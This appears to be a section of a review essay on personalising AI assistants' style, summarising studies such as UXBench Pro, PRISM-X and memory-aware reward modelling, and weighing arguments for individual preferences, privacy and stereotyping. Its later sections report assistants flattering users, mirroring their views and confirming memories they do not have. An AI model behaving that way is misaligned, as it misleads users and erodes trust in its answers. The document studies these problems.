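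How well this approach serves a minority style depends on how much earlier training has narrowed the model's range of responses. If the chat model still gives a short answer one time in five, 16 drafts will include at least one about 97% of the time. If it gives one in a thousand, that falls to less than 2%, and no selection method can choose a style that is missing from the drafts. The overlap measure is also limited because people don't necessarily want an assistant to write the way they do. Someone who types terse, misspelled questions may still prefer a full and careful reply.

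## Whether answers fitted to the user serve the user better

A company may be able to predict which of two answers a user will choose and still fail to write an answer the user likes. For example, a reward model may correctly learn that someone prefers short answers, but an assistant given this information may cut the part the person needed.

### Better predictions but weaker answers

*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested both tasks on logs from a widely used Chinese assistant. Each user's profile listed feedback habits, age, phone price, amount of AI use, life stage, region and schooling.

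For the prediction task, the researchers collected 200 pairs of answers in which the user's choice seemed to depend on style. Some users had chosen between two answers side by side, and others had asked the assistant to try again. Eighteen general language models and one reward model that they had trained then tried to predict each user's choice. The profile made all 19 models more accurate, by 10.7 percentage points on average, and raised the reward model's accuracy from 62% to 76%. The profile did not improve average accuracy on pairs where the choice depended on the user's situation or underlying need.

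Human annotators who saw the conversations without the profiles matched the users' style choices 81% of the time, more often than any judge that had a profile. Many of these choices may therefore reflect what most readers would want in reply to the request rather than individual taste.

For the writing task, seven assistants answered 1,000 requests twice, once with the user's profile and once without. The reward model, which also saw the profile, preferred the fitted answer in only 45.2% of comparisons. The results varied widely with users' feedback habits:

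| User's feedback over 30 days | Fitted answer preferred |
|---|---|
| Expressive (frequent and mixed) | 62.8% |
| Critical (mostly negative) | 61.3% |
| Lenient (mostly positive) | 43.9% |
| Silent (almost none) | 39.5% |
| Light (occasional) | 38.1% |

Silent and light users account for about two-thirds of the cases. If each group counts equally, the overall figure is 49.9%.

The judge may explain part of the gap between groups. It learned from cases in which users asked the assistant to try again, which Hong and colleagues count as feedback. Silent users rarely make such requests, so the judge had little chance to learn what they like.

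The researchers also checked whether the judge's preference depended on seeing the right profile or just any profile. The judge preferred the fitted answers 37.5% of the time without a profile and 45.2% of the time with the user's true profile. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of that increase, lowering the figure to about 41%. Hong and colleagues conclude that the match between user and profile matters, and it does seem to account for most of the increase. But they scrambled the profile only for the judge. Giving scrambled profiles to the assistants would show whether the right profile helps them write better answers than a wrong one.

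Six of the seven assistants systematically shortened their answers when they had a profile. GPT-5.5, the exception, was the only one whose fitted answers were preferred in all five groups, in 57% to 72% of comparisons. Across the assistants, the more an assistant shortened its answers, the less often its fitted answers were preferred (a correlation of 0.96). Hong and colleagues suggest that useful personalisation changes the content of an answer instead of making a general change of style.

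Seven assistants are too few to put much weight on a correlation, though, and the judge may simply rate longer answers higher. All the test cases came from conversations that drew negative feedback, and excessive length was one of the most common faults, so some of these users presumably wanted less text.

Profiles were most useful at the start of a conversation. The judge preferred fitted answers 50.2% of the time when there were no earlier turns and 39.6% after four or more. By then the user has shown what they want, and a general profile may only distract the assistant.

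None of the seven profile entries records a style preference, and the price of a phone is poor evidence of whether its owner likes headings. The 45.2% figure is therefore a reason not to guess style from such details, but it provides little evidence about an assistant that knows its user wants "short, plain answers". The users also never saw the new answers.

### Trials with real users

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked users themselves, bringing back 530 people who had rated answers for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. On four occasions, each person talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which.

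The first model was a generic 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The second was the same model after DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings. The third was trained on the same ratings but also had a code for each person, as in P-RLHF. The fourth was a generic model with a description of the person in its prompt.

| Model | First answer chosen | Rating (0–100), compared with generic | Weekly price people would pay, compared with generic |
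|---|---|---|---|
| Personal code | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Description in prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

The comparison between the first two rows is the most relevant to the criticism of pooling. Both models were trained on the same people's ratings, but only one was given a code identifying each rater. Pooled training achieved three-quarters of the gain in ratings, and the personal code added about 1.5 points out of 100.

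Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already adapt to people through the subjects they raise. An average gain of 1.5 points could also hide a large benefit for a few people with unusual tastes. The researchers have released their data, so someone could check whether the personal code was more helpful to participants whose original ratings went against the majority more often.

Length explains much of the fourth model's poor result. Its first answers averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 355 for the two trained ones. With each extra 100 characters, the odds that a participant would choose an answer rose by 57%. After the researchers allowed for length, the fourth model's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant, while the personal code still beat the generic model. But all these answers were only about 45 to 60 words long,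 so the result doesn't show that people would prefer 400 words to 200.

The content of the description seems to matter too. Models that received only demographic details, such as age and employment, were rated 52 on average. Those that also received a summary of the person's stated wishes and past choices averaged 59, about the same as the generic model. These averages suggest that the demographics-only prompt caused nearly all the loss, although Kirk and colleagues call the differences between their prompts minimal.

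They then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the four models correctly overall but identified the participant's favourite only 32% of the time, against 25% by chance. When it read the participant's real conversations, it did so 40% of the time. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. Simulated users may therefore be good enough for comparing models' average popularity, but they provide weak evidence that a method suits a particular person.

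*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also reports that people preferred answers that drew on their stored memories less often than answers that didn't. When the prompt told the assistant to use memories where relevant, people preferred the answer with memory 38.7% of the time and the one without it 41.9%. When the prompt urged the assistant to use personal details wherever possible, those figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

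Whether people preferred answers with memory depended heavily on the assistant. Under the ordinary prompt, they preferred the answers with memory from Claude Opus 5 (48% to 37%) and GPT-5.2 (44% to 35%), but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without it (60% to 31%). The researchers selected questions where memory changed the answer most, so these figures don't describe everyday use.

Automatic judges overrated answers with memory in this study. On pairs where people had a clear preference, people chose the answer with memory 45% of the time, compared with 67% for a GPT-5.2 judge and 81% for a reward model. In *UXBench Pro*, by contrast, the judge usually marked fitted answers down. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) found that four language-model judges predicted real users' satisfaction with personalised research reports no better than always guessing the most common verdict.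 A company can't correct for judges like these by assuming that they always overrate fitted answers or always underrate them.

A longer trial found no general benefit. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had access to their answers to a long survey, another to their earlier conversations, and a third had no information about them. People noticed the personalisation but did not find the personalised versions more useful, competent or appropriate. The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it may have missed smaller gains.

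On the first day, people were less willing to take advice from either personalised version. The version with memory had nothing stored yet, so Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions to personalise may have caused the difference.

*ExPerT* (2026) reports a clearer success. Sixteen people rated answers to questions they had previously asked about chemistry, computer science or business. Answers fitted to their own estimate of their expertise averaged 4.01 out of 5, and those fitted to a predicted level averaged 3.98. Both scored higher than answers written without that information. The trial is small, but the result makes sense, because knowing someone's expertise helps an assistant decide what to explain, whereas knowing their age or what they did on their last holiday usually doesn't.

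### Remembering how someone wants to be answered

An assistant that learns a user's style also has to recall it at the right moment. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li and colleagues compared several kinds of memory. Without memory, assistants chose the setting the simulated user wanted 49.6% of the time, versus 45.2% for random choices. Three memory systems that search past conversations did no better, at about 50%. A system that keeps a file of notes and reads the whole file every time reached 59.2%.

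The search systems often stored the preference but failed to retrieve it, because they look for text that resembles the current request. A request about a meeting brings up earlier meetings, not the user's complaint about unwanted reminders. A usable preference appeared in the retrieved text in only 7 of 334 sampled cases, compared with 60 of 111 for the file of notes.

The notes caused a different problem, because the assistant applied work preferences to private life and vice versa. When a user wanted different settings in the two contexts, it got both right 14% of the time, compared with 22% without memory.

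Even an assistant that perfectly remembered a user's preferences would sometimes fail to follow them. When the researchers told the assistants which setting the user wanted, the assistants nearly always selected it. But for five difficult settings, including terse answers and hidden reasoning, only 60% of the replies followed the setting well, compared with 95% for the other 25. The assistants kept adding explanations the user didn't want.

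Rahman, Sun and colleagues (2025) also found in *LikeBench* that models that remember more about users don't necessarily give answers those users like more. Qwen3 recalled 43 facts per simulated user with 93% accuracy, while DeepSeek R1 recalled 17 with 86% accuracy. Yet the simulated users gave DeepSeek R1 3.67 out of 5 for qualities such as length, formality and humour, and gave Qwen3 2.87. Having the model update a short summary of the user's preferences after every turn raised GPT-5's score from 3.94 to 4.06, but did not help the three weakest models.

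### Settings, memory and the loss of GPT-4o

Commercial assistants mostly personalise by adding text to the prompt. Users write some of this text themselves, as with ChatGPT's custom instructions, and some comes from memories of earlier conversations. In 2025 OpenAI also gave ChatGPT a choice of preset personalities. With a preset, users don't have to describe what they want, but it works only if the model keeps to the chosen style.

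In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested that the new model felt colder, and within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. The protests showed how strongly some people felt about how a model answers, but not how many felt that way, since contented users had no reason to protest. Ordinary votes between two answers can fail to capture this strength of feeling.

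Custom instructions already existed, so the protesters either hadn't tried them or hadn't found them an adequate substitute. Warmth is a legitimate thing to miss, but it is unclear how much of what they missed was flattery. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that April because it flattered users too much.

### The case for individual preferences

Gârbacea (2026) makes the general case for personalization in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, a position paper for ICML, a major machine-learning conference. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, pooled training favours directness. A user who prefers caveats may also be in the minority on formality and detail, and then the model suits them badly in all three respects.

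If 60% of users hold the majority preference on each of three independent features of style, only 22% hold it on all three. A model that always follows the majority would miss at least one preference of the other 78%.

Gârbacea also argues that pooling satisfies everybody only partly. That can happen when a compromise style wins, as medium-length answers did in the earlier example. In the 60/40 case, however, optimisation gives the majority almost exactly what it wants and the minority very little.

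One objection to Gârbacea's argument is that current models are good enough, since hundreds of millions of people use them. Gârbacea replies that satisfied users have never tried a personalised model, so they can't know what they are missing. Participants in *PRISM-X* did try one, and on average they liked it only slightly more than a model trained on pooled ratings. This result seriously challenges the argument, although it comes from one small model and about 45 ratings per person.

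Another objection is that preferences are too unstable to learn. Gârbacea accepts that some preferences change with the situation but considers communication style relatively stable. *PRISM-X* gives this view some support. When participants saw what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Some may have agreed too readily with their own words, and fewer than half took the chance to edit them.

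Prompt length looks like a weaker objection. In *PRISM-X*, each person's code took up the space of ten tokens in the prompt, while the written descriptions took up 17 to 58 times as much.

Gârbacea also claims that personalisation can help the minority without making anyone else worse off. That is possible in principle, because one person's short answer doesn't shorten anybody else's. But clumsy personalisation can make the service worse for the person it is meant to help, as it did for the people who preferred Gemini's answers without memory.

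Critics also warn that a model with detailed information about its users could manipulate them. Gârbacea takes the risk seriously but replies that imposing majority preferences is also a form of manipulation. This stretches the meaning of "manipulation", because a default that doesn't fit someone's tastes may serve them badly, but it doesn't exploit knowledge of their weaknesses.

### Bluntness, praise, warnings and dialect

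Gârbacea would let users personalise style, tone, length and format, but keep factual accuracy and safety-critical information the same for everyone. Gârbacea would also add safeguards for topics that involve values or strong emotions. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues similarly proposed in 2024 that users could adjust an assistant within limits set by law and by the company. These limits are close to the definition of a legitimate preference, but some requests about manner also affect content.

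Users can legitimately prefer bluntness, but the assistant should not become more certain as it becomes more blunt, because "I don't know" is also a blunt answer. Users may also want bluntness only in some situations, so an assistant that criticizes someone's code harshly should not carry that tone over to a conversation about a bereavement.

A request for praise is partly legitimate, because an assistant can usually find something to praise honestly and warmly. But a reward model trained on this user's choices will not easily distinguish honest praise from flattery, since the user will choose both.

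Whether an assistant may leave out warnings depends on what the warnings do. A nurse who asks it to stop recommending a doctor probably loses nothing. But if two medicines interact dangerously, the warning is part of a correct answer, and the assistant should give it in one plain sentence. A permanent "no warnings" setting is riskier than a single request, because the user can't know in advance which warnings they are giving up.

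The dialect case is different because the user may have expressed no preference. An assistant that notices features of African American English and starts imitating them is guessing what the person wants. Speakers of the dialect often preferred standard English in written chats, and imitation can make replies more stereotyped. If a user asks for a dialect, that preference is legitimate, but otherwise the assistant should understand the dialect without copying it.

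### Personalisation and agreement

A profile records what the user believes as well as how they like to be answered, which gives the assistant more opportunities to agree with them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links memory profiles with more unwarranted agreement. But memory profiles did not increase it in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because that model built poor profiles, and user context did not increase it in GPT-5.1. The paper suggests that models often personalise by mirroring the user's views and values.

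*OP-Bench* (2026) tests three forms of this problem. An assistant may accept a false statement, endorse an exaggerated claim about values, or confirm a memory that it doesn't have. The last form occurs only in assistants with memory. For example, a user might say "as I told you last week" about something they never said, and the assistant might act as if it remembered.

Training on ratings can increase sycophancy even without a profile. In *PRISM-X*, the two trained models scored 0.5 points higher than the others on a ten-point sycophancy scale. When the researchers controlled for length and other traits, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating about 2.3 points higher out of 100. They combined the pooled and personal models in this analysis, so the increase can't be attributed to personalisation. A personal code could still make sycophancy worse for some people, because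 it can learn to give more flattery to users who reward it most.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a test that would help explain why a model agrees with a user more when it has a profile. The test puts the same question to a model with no profile, with the user's own profile, and with the profile of a very different person. If the wrong profile increases agreement as much as the right one, the cause is the presence of personal text rather than its fit with the user's views.

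### Stereotypes and private data

Profiles built from personal details can lead to stereotyping. An assistant that learns that its user lives in a village and left school early might simplify an answer the person could easily have followed. Hong and colleagues warn that their profile entries are crude and may carry demographic bias. In their tests, the judge preferred fitted answers for rural users only 40% of the time. Fitted answers did about as badly for several other groups, so this figure alone doesn't show that stereotyping was the cause.

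Many people also dislike having their preferences inferred. *PRISM-X* participants gave an average acceptability rating of 74 out of 100 to methods that use explicit judgements or stated wishes, and 53 to methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history. They considered chat history useful but felt it gave them less control.

Inferred preferences can reveal more than the user intended. Gârbacea notes that a system may be able to predict political views or health conditions from apparently harmless preferences. A chatbot's memory may also encourage people to disclose more. In the five-day trial, personal disclosures rose slightly faster among people whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations, although they did not report sharing more.

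Personalising style requires much less information than this. A summary such as "short, no headings, blunt" reveals little about a person. The personal codes in *PRISM-X* are harder to inspect, though they come from ratings that people give deliberately. A company that uses such codes could show each user the same answer with and without their code, and let them switch the code off.
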